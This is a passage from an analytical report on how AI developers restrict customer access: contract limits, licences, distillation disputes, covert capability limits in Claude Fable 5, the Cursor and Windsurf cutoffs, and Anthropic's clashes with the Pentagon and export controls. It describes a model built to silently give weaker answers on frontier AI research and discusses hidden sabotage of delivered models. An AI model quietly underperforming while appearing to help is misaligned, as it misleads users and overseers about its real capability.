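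The limits on damages matter most if the service fails. Suppose Calder pays Anthropic 2 million dollars a year and loses access for ten working days. With 20,000 claims waiting, it spends 5 million dollars on temporary handlers. That expense probably counts as the cost of a substitute, so Calder would recover none of it. If Anthropic had used its right to suspend access, it would owe nothing at all, even if its suspicion was reasonable at the time but later proved wrong.

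Similar limits are common in business software, and no developer could afford to insure every customer's whole business at API prices. Both developers will, however, defend a customer whom a third party sues over intellectual property in a model's outputs, although OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude customers who should have known that the output was infringing. But a legal bill over a copied paragraph is a much smaller danger to Calder than a week without claims handling.

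### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot stop someone from using them by suspending an account, so its conditions depend on the licence. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 prohibited customers from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A year later, Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 but required anyone who built a new model from it to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

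Calder could easily comply with the naming rule. The earlier licence would have prohibited it from using Llama's answers to train another developer's model, making it harder to transfer its knowledge of claims to that model.

Some lawmakers nevertheless rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to make their licensees keep a feature that marks content as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation doesn't delete the licensee's copy of the system, so if the licensee keeps using it, someone has to go to court to stop them.

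### Would a court enforce the terms?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that American courts would enforce many of these conditions. They argue that a traditional software licence works because the licensor holds the copyright and can attach conditions to its permission. But AI companies generally do not claim to own outputs, and under current law they probably could not. Their rights in model weights are also uncertain, because a court might treat weights as a purely functional set of numbers, which copyright does not protect.

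The point about outputs became stronger in 2025, when an American appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The ruling also makes Calder's ownership of its outputs less valuable. If Claude writes Calder's guide to assessing roof damage without enough human authorship, a competitor that obtains the guide may be free to copy it.

Developers can reply that they do not need copyright because the customer agreed to a contract. Henderson and Lemley answer with the doctrine of pre-emption, under which federal copyright law can override a state-law claim, including a contract claim, that would create much the same right as copyright. They compare the restrictions to a dictionary publisher forbidding readers to use a word they learned from the dictionary. Courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce contracts that forbid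 copying material copyright does not protect, while others are more willing, so the result could depend on where the case is heard.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. If Calder posts its roofing guide online, another company can train a model on it without accepting Anthropic's terms. Some restrictions on land bind every later owner, but Henderson and Lemley write that the terms do not "run with" the output in this way. They also expect federal laws against computer intrusion or breaking digital locks to give AI companies little help.

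Bans on competition are probably the least enforceable terms. Antitrust law and a related doctrine against misusing copyright could void them, even where a court would uphold other parts of the contract. Henderson and Lemley consider the bans harmful and find it ironic that companies train on other people's content and then forbid others to train on theirs.

They have more sympathy for rules on responsible use, such as bans on creating fake intimate images, and think developers might be able to make a few of these easier to enforce. But they would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit. For example, if Calder's human-review rule were a statute, it would apply to every insurer whichever model it used, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

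#### Why developers rarely sue

By late 2024, no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of such terms, according to Henderson and Lemley, although there had been good test cases. When people used openly released image generators to make fake intimate images, which the licences prohibited, the San Francisco City Attorney sued but no developer did. Henderson and Lemley think developers held back because their legal position is weak, since companies this large can afford lawyers. That is plausible, though a developer might also decide not to sue because the defendant has no money, or because losing one case would show every other customer that the terms are weak.

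Anthropic's contract limits damages for both sides. On their face, the limits cap what a business customer owes for training a competing model on Claude at 12 months' fees, and exclude Anthropic's lost profits. A customer that paid 100,000 dollars could cause far more damage than that. A court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate wrongdoing, and Anthropic could still ask for a court order to stop the customer. OpenAI's agreement lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which makes suing for damages more worthwhile.

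Arbitration also slows the development of the law. If most disputes between developers and business customers end in private hearings, few will produce a precedent that clarifies Calder's legal position. The customer's location adds to the uncertainty, because both companies put European customers under Irish law, where the American doctrine of pre-emption does not apply.

Winning the legal argument might give Calder the right to train its own filter on answers it had already received. It would still have no right to further answers, because pre-emption limits what developers can forbid people to copy but does not require them to keep serving anyone.

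### Enforcing terms without a court

A developer that runs its own model can enforce most terms itself. Anthropic monitors use and, if it suspects a violation, may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. If Calder thinks Anthropic has made a mistake, Calder has to start the dispute, and its claims may be stalled while it does so.

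Filters act even faster because they can block an answer as the model produces it. Anthropic states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the customer broke a rule. For example, a claims agent reading a fire investigator's report on a home-made incendiary device might trigger a filter meant to stop arsonists. Anthropic offers adjusted filters to approved users in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Service Specific Terms* let it change or end such programmes, and keep and review data from certain models despite earlier promises not to retain it.

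Developers enforce some of their terms loosely. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice that their developers' terms ruled out. Monitoring customers' use also means looking at material they consider confidential. A customer can break a loosely enforced term for years and then lose its account over it, which gives the developer more discretion than a rule it always enforced would.

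#### The disputes over distillation

Some practices are easier for developers to police than to litigate. One is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It began as an open research practice. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on answers from ChatGPT. Many public datasets of AI-written text followed, despite developers' terms of use.

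The disputes became much larger in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee.

To win damages, Anthropic would have to prove who controlled the accounts and that its terms bound those people. It would also have to persuade a court or arbitrator to protect text it does not claim to own. It would then have to collect the money in China. A developer that had only bought the answers from someone else might never have accepted the terms.

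Closing the accounts requires none of this. The ban on Chinese-owned customers makes it even easier, because Anthropic can turn a company away based on who owns it, without proving what it did with Claude's answers. The main weakness is that closing an account only stops further collection, and the answers already collected remain useful for training.

Honest customers bear part of the burden of policing, since they face identity checks and could be wrongly suspended. Calder has another stake in the dispute, because Moonshot AI makes Kimi, the open models on which American companies spend the most. It is unclear how much of Kimi's quality comes from distillation. If much of it does, successful policing would leave the open models further behind, and Calder would have a weaker alternative the next time its supplier changed the terms.

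## Case reports: owners who withdrew, limited or rationed access

OpenAI and Anthropic have each moved to cut off a customer after a competitor set out to buy it, and Anthropic has kept its strongest models from most of the public. These decisions are well documented because they mostly affected software developers and AI researchers, whose complaints are public. None of these decisions involved an insurer, but Calder Mutual depends on the same companies.

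### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier models, and that users would not be able to tell. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's examples, which include building the systems for a model's main training run and designing AI chips.

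TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes three ways Anthropic could limit the model's answers: altering the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" (a pattern that pushes the model's calculations in a chosen direction), or adjusting a small set of weights. The model would still answer, so the user would have no sign that it could have done better. Requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, went visibly to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

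Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The share of requests affected could be much larger within those organisations. If they made up 0.1 percent of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have received a weakened answer. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

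Anthropic's safety reason for the limits was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. It also said that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the limits would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule. It did not explain the secrecy until later, in a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that this takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

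Critics thought Anthropic was protecting itself from rivals. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI. He objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is more sympathetic to the restriction itself and treats Anthropic's reasons as legitimate even if they were partly competitive.

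Howard has a point. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, Anthropic's own use of the model is dangerous too, unless Anthropic is more careful than the developers it excludes. Anthropic may well be more careful, but its competitors probably think the same of themselves. The restriction served both safety and Anthropic's business, and we can't tell from the case which mattered more.

The people most affected were AI researchers outside Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model, since a hidden limit could lower its score without anyone knowing why. The filters could also catch people who were not building frontier models. In a comment on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, one reader complained that a question about a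 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, had triggered the filters.

A customer might even encounter such a limit while trying to become less dependent on Anthropic. If Calder asked Fable 5 to help it set up machines for training an open-weight claims model, a filter might misclassify the work as frontier development, and Calder would probably blame its own engineers for the poor results.

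Researchers who knew about the limits could switch to another developer's model. But a customer who doesn't know that the service has become worse has no reason to leave, however many other suppliers there are. Besanson's foreclosure model lets customers respond to the quality they get, which assumes that they can see it. In this case customers found out because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, even if few people read as far as that paragraph.

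Protests began within hours. By late the next evening, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised *System Card* (2026) with a new description of the limits.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred the company to drop it. Lambert, who develops open models, wanted an exemption for academics and nonprofit researchers, but wrote that the secrecy had reduced his trust more than a disclosed restriction would have. He could now at least test whether Fable 5 would do a task and plan accordingly.

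### Cursor loses its neutrality

Cursor was a popular code editor that let users choose between several companies' models. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in a $60 billion share deal. SpaceX already owned xAI, which trains the Grok models, so Anysphere, a large OpenAI customer, now belonged to an OpenAI competitor.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It described the 76 days' notice as the longest the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI could end supply because the contract let it cancel for a limited period after a change of control.

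OpenAI said it withdrew because it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the admission concerned using OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Cursor would have given SpaceX a large supply of such outputs, covering tasks from writing code to finding errors in it. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

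OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex because developers would have one fewer good place to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI would lose Cursor's fees, though IDC expected some of the usage through Cursor to move to Codex or to developers' own API accounts.

OpenAI acknowledged that the developers using Cursor had done nothing wrong. They could keep using OpenAI's models in the editor by opening their own API accounts and paying standard prices, but they would lose Cursor's built-in billing and automatic model selection. They could also switch to Claude or Grok. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours Anthropic said it would add compute for Claude in Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", while Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the company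 was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models there. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. It also credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

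Cursor's users therefore never lost the OpenAI models they already had, although the editor went about three months without a right to new ones. The dispute's cost to SpaceX is harder to determine. Cursor's revenue between the takeover and 30 September was 608 million dollars, or nearly 13 million a day, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). This doesn't suggest a collapse, but OpenAI's existing models were available throughout that period. Ehsan also notes that many developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral, and may see the Grok name as a sign of lock-in.

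### Windsurf had less than five days

Anthropic had given a similar code editor, Windsurf, much less warning in June 2025. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice (DevX, *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*). News reports said that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for 3 billion dollars, though van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, notes that Windsurf was still independent as far as was publicly known.

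Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision to cut Windsurf's access by saying that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also blamed a shortage of compute. The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf also did not get direct access to Claude 4 when the model launched, while Cursor and GitHub Copilot apparently did.

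Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free users and for trial users of its paid plan. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf also discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to take some of the load. Users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API accounts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led to the loss of access, later fell through.

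| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that restricted access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Competitor buying the customer | OpenAI; the deal collapsed | SpaceX; the deal closed |
| Notice | Less than 5 days | 76 days, then an extension |
| Access to the supplier's new models | No direct access to Claude 4 at launch | None until the new agreement |
| What users could still do | Use Gemini, or their own API accounts | Use Claude or Grok, or their own API accounts |

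OpenAI gave Cursor more time partly because their contract set a maximum notice period, which OpenAI chose to give in full. Anthropic's standard terms give only 30 days, so Calder would do well to ask for a longer notice period before asking for a discount.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor in 2026, although Cursor by then belonged to SpaceX, which trains competing models. Windsurf would have been in the same position under OpenAI. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it needs SpaceX's compute. Losing that compute in a dispute over a code editor could have cost Anthropic far more than Cursor's fees were worth. Calder supplies nothing that Anthropic needs, so it cannot count on the same protection.

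The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* reports that the Windsurf decision also alarmed people at Cursor, another Anthropic customer, well before SpaceX bought Cursor. The account is secondhand and relies on unnamed employees. Anthropic executives had privately described their own coding tool, Claude Code, as more a research effort than a commercial one, but it quickly became popular with developers. Cursor later built its own model. If the account is right, Cursor behaved much like Hart's power plant owner, who pays extra to avoid depending on one mine.

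### Keeping the strongest models for a few

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Everyone else was limited to weaker models for about two months.

Fable 5 closed most of that gap in June. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it fit for general use, and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

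#### The security case

A model that can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it is useful to both the program's maker and criminals. The maker has to write a fix and wait for customers to install it, while a criminal can attack any system that still has the flaw. Giving the maker access to the model first reduces the maker's disadvantage. If the maker finds a flaw in April and most customers have installed the fix by June, releasing the model to the public in June does less harm than releasing it in April would have.

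The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This is stronger evidence for withholding the model from attackers than for the benefits of Project Glasswing, because organisations securing their software mainly need help finding flaws.

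A delay also helps only temporarily. Other developers will reach the same level, and open-weight models tend to follow a few months later. Once an open model has similar hacking skills, nobody can restrict it to selected users. A head start therefore helps only if the partners use it to fix their software.

#### Who benefits

The partners benefit most directly, because they can fix their software before attackers get similar tools. Their customers benefit too. If Calder runs its claims system on a partner's cloud, its data becomes safer even though Calder has no access to the model. But the programme might not cover the claims portal that Calder wrote itself, while an insurer with access could secure its own portal first.

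Partners may also gain a commercial advantage over their competitors. A firm that tries a new model two months early learns what it can do and can start planning products around it. The advantage would be smaller if partners could use the model only for security testing.

Calder finds the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much easier to live with than the April arrangement, because Fable 5 should read an ordinary roofing invoice just as well as Mythos 5. In Besanson's terms, the tier gap is close to zero for most of Calder's work but still large for hacking and a few other subjects. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* adds that buyers can no longer rely on benchmark scores to know what they will get in practice, so they now have to ask who decides when they get the model's full capability.

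False alarms remain a problem. The day after the launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filters sent the question to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. An insurer that handles medical reports could trigger such filters quite often. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the new model performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, so with each false alarm Calder would lose roughly the improvement it was paying for.

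Better filters still made the wider release possible. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic introduced a new filter earlier in 2026 that catches harmful requests more reliably and costs far less to run. If a filter can separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, security no longer justifies withholding the whole model from the public, because the owner can block only the dangerous requests.

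#### The November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

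Existing customers keep the models they already use, including Claude Fable 5.2, and can buy newer ones from Anthropic's competitors. The pause therefore does little immediate harm to a firm like Calder. It would matter more to a software company that has built its product around Claude and now competes with products built on a newer OpenAI model.

Anthropic also gives up sales during the pause, and some of its customers will go to competitors. This makes the pause a poor way to shut out rivals and is some evidence that the safety motive is sincere. Anthropic similarly gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, although that decision also hurt potential competitors.

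However, a pause on general release does not stop the owner from using a new model itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. If the public has to wait several months, Anthropic's researchers could use the model for most of that time while nobody else can buy it. Howard complained about this imbalance, which could also allow the feedback loop Korinek and Vipra described, with each internal model helping to build the next.

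Security is another argument for this, because Anthropic can supervise its own staff more closely than millions of strangers. But this argument applies only to misuse by outsiders. It doesn't address the danger of AI speeding up AI research, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the limits in Fable 5.

### Does the option to leave restrain owners?

Under the foreclosure model, Cursor should have been fairly safe, because it was a large customer and its users could switch to Claude from a menu. OpenAI announced the cut-off anyway. The option to switch may have helped later, when OpenAI stood to lose Cursor's fees and Anthropic was ready to serve the same developers. But OpenAI also obtained the protections against distillation that it had wanted, and these might have changed its mind even without pressure from competitors.

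Windsurf also had alternatives, and Anthropic still cut its access. In both cases, other suppliers limited the damage to users but did not prevent the decision. The model leaves out a reason for the decision: the supplier worried about what the customer's new owner would learn from the supplier's outputs, or did not want to serve that owner. Higher fees from Cursor would have done little to reduce the risk of distillation, because more use also means more outputs to copy.

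Fable 5 fits the theory better in one respect, because its hidden limits were the kind of quiet drop in quality that Besanson and Celani expected owners to use against rivals. Anthropic ended the secrecy in less than two days, too soon for many customers to have left. Public anger probably mattered more than lost customers, though it helped that the angry researchers could take their work elsewhere and influence other buyers. Lambert was not reassured, and saw the company's ability to treat users this way and still lead the market as a sign of concentrated power.

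These cases cannot show how often owners use their powers, because nobody publishes a full list of the accounts that developers suspend, slow down or turn away. Reporters are also more likely to cover a feud between Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman than a billing dispute at an insurer, so dramatic conflicts between well-known companies are over-represented. Quiet reductions in quality are probably under-reported, since customers have to notice them first.

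Publicity may also affect how a case ends. Anthropic backed down over Fable 5 while prominent researchers were attacking it online, so reported cases may make owners look more willing to reverse their decisions than they usually are. The cases do establish that owners can, and sometimes will, restrict even large customers within days or weeks. If Anthropic suspended Calder's account by mistake, few people outside the company would notice, so Calder would have to rely on its contract and a backup model.

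## Case reports: governments and owners in conflict

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off customers like Cursor or Windsurf, but must themselves obey the American government. Anthropic clashed with the government twice in 2026. The company refused to change its terms for the military and lost the military as a customer. A few months later, it switched off its two newest models worldwide to comply with an order that covered only foreigners.

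### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for these agencies was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

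In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

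The two sides disagreed over what Hart calls residual control. A clause allowing all lawful uses would let the Department decide every case the contract did not foresee. Under Anthropic's terms, an unforeseen operation might raise the question of what counts as mass surveillance, and Anthropic would have a say in deciding it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, later said that Anthropic had expected the Department to call the company in real time to request an exception.

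On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. He also said the Defense Production Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government needs it.

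Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban would have affected companies that had nothing to do with the dispute. If Calder Mutual insured homes on a military base under a government contract, it would have had to choose between that contract and its claims system. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Justice Department later accepted that contractors could still use Claude for other work. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions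 of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Department sent Anthropic two letters, each based on a different statute. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California. It had to challenge the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the statute behind that letter requires challenges to go directly to that court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

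| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do, besides listed acts such as sabotage | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Department objected to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its views |
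| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. One refers to an adversary who subverts a system, which sounds like a spy or a saboteur, not an American company that states its conditions openly in a contract. The other covers "any person". According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" in that statute to mean only arranging, operating or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean only declining to allow its use. Neither word required a bad motive, so a supplier that builds limits into a model could be a supply-chain risk however good its reasons were.

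The judges also disagreed about free speech, which the statutes cannot explain because the same Constitution applied in both courts. Lin concluded from the government's behavior that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. It had accepted the two bans for about two years and threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The D.C. Circuit thought judges owed the Department more deference on national security and accepted its explanation that the contract term was essential.

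The California case also covered the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Those measures are much harder to explain as caution about a product than the Department's own decision to stop using Claude.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off in a war?

Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. An ordinary API customer has good reason to worry about this, but the Department had much less reason to, because Anthropic only delivered the model to the Department or its main contractor. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was in place. The government retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

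The Department therefore had much of the protection that an open-weight model would have given it, even though Claude is closed. Anthropic's two bans were only written terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Calder is too small to get such an arrangement and would have to rely on the API.

But Anthropic could still influence the model before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A delivered model also goes out of date. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, saying that AI would be "totally different" in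 three months. The Department would soon need a new version, and Anthropic would decide how to train it.

Lin answered a similar worry by saying that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the government had not explained why this was insufficient. Testing would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but it might miss one that quietly did some tasks less well, as Fable 5 was designed to do for frontier AI research. Anthropic disclosed those limits, and there is no evidence that it put anything similar in the military's models, but Fable 5 shows that a developer can build such limits into a model.

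The courts also gave different weight to an incident during an overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a dispute over whether the bans covered the operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's account of what appears to be the same incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection, though a commander might still find it unsettling that a supplier had asked.

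### The dissent and the next appeal

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She thought Congress had written the statute to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor with an ordinary contract would count as certain to manipulate its product if it could enforce restrictions the Department found unreasonable, even if it had announced them before the Department bought anything.

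Both readings have support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", which supports the majority's reading. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson and argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own record supported the other reading.

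On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

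For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that the wider measures remain blocked because Lin set them aside and made her order permanent.

So far neither side has been able to force its terms on the other. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost a customer that had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department never got Claude without the bans and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the break. The Department did not use the Defense Production Act. Doing so would have tested whether the government can make an owner supply a model on the government's terms.

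The Department also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, six times the notice period in Anthropic's standard terms. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### An order about nationality

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic had to immediately stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

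The order applied to foreign nationals, including those in the United States, so blocking access from other countries would not have been enough. A French engineer in Boston would still have had access, and an American in Paris would have lost it unnecessarily. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Users' nationality is especially difficult to check when the customer is a business. Calder's software sends 2,000 claims a day through one company account, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the employee who reads an answer is Canadian. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because the only control Anthropic could use quickly applied to everyone. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, Americans could have kept their access.

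The government then let some users back in before others:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Government approves access for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls; Anthropic still in talks about access for its other partners |
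| 1 July | Available worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

Foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 at the same time as American ones but waited longer to get it back, so they lost more of the head start over attackers that early access was meant to give them. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services, which it promised to do as quickly as possible.

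The shutdown probably did limited damage, because few companies can have built important systems around Fable 5 in three days and the order did not cover older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. An order against a model that Calder had used for two years would be much worse, because Calder would have to replace it without notice and could not expect compensation under Anthropic's terms.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

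Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the dispute left customers around the world with a slightly worse product.

Anthropic also promised the government that officials could test important new models and their safeguards before general release, and that it would tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards. It will provide staff and compute for joint research and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Anthropic does not describe the promises as a condition for lifting the controls, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was off the market.

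Anthropic plays down the danger, as one would expect. It reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that the Amazon report said Fable 5 had found. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But officials could not have known on the first day how much the technique would unlock, and a short halt while they found out seems defensible. An 18-day halt is harder to justify, particularly if the tests on other models were as easy to run as Anthropic suggests.

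### One switch, two possible hands

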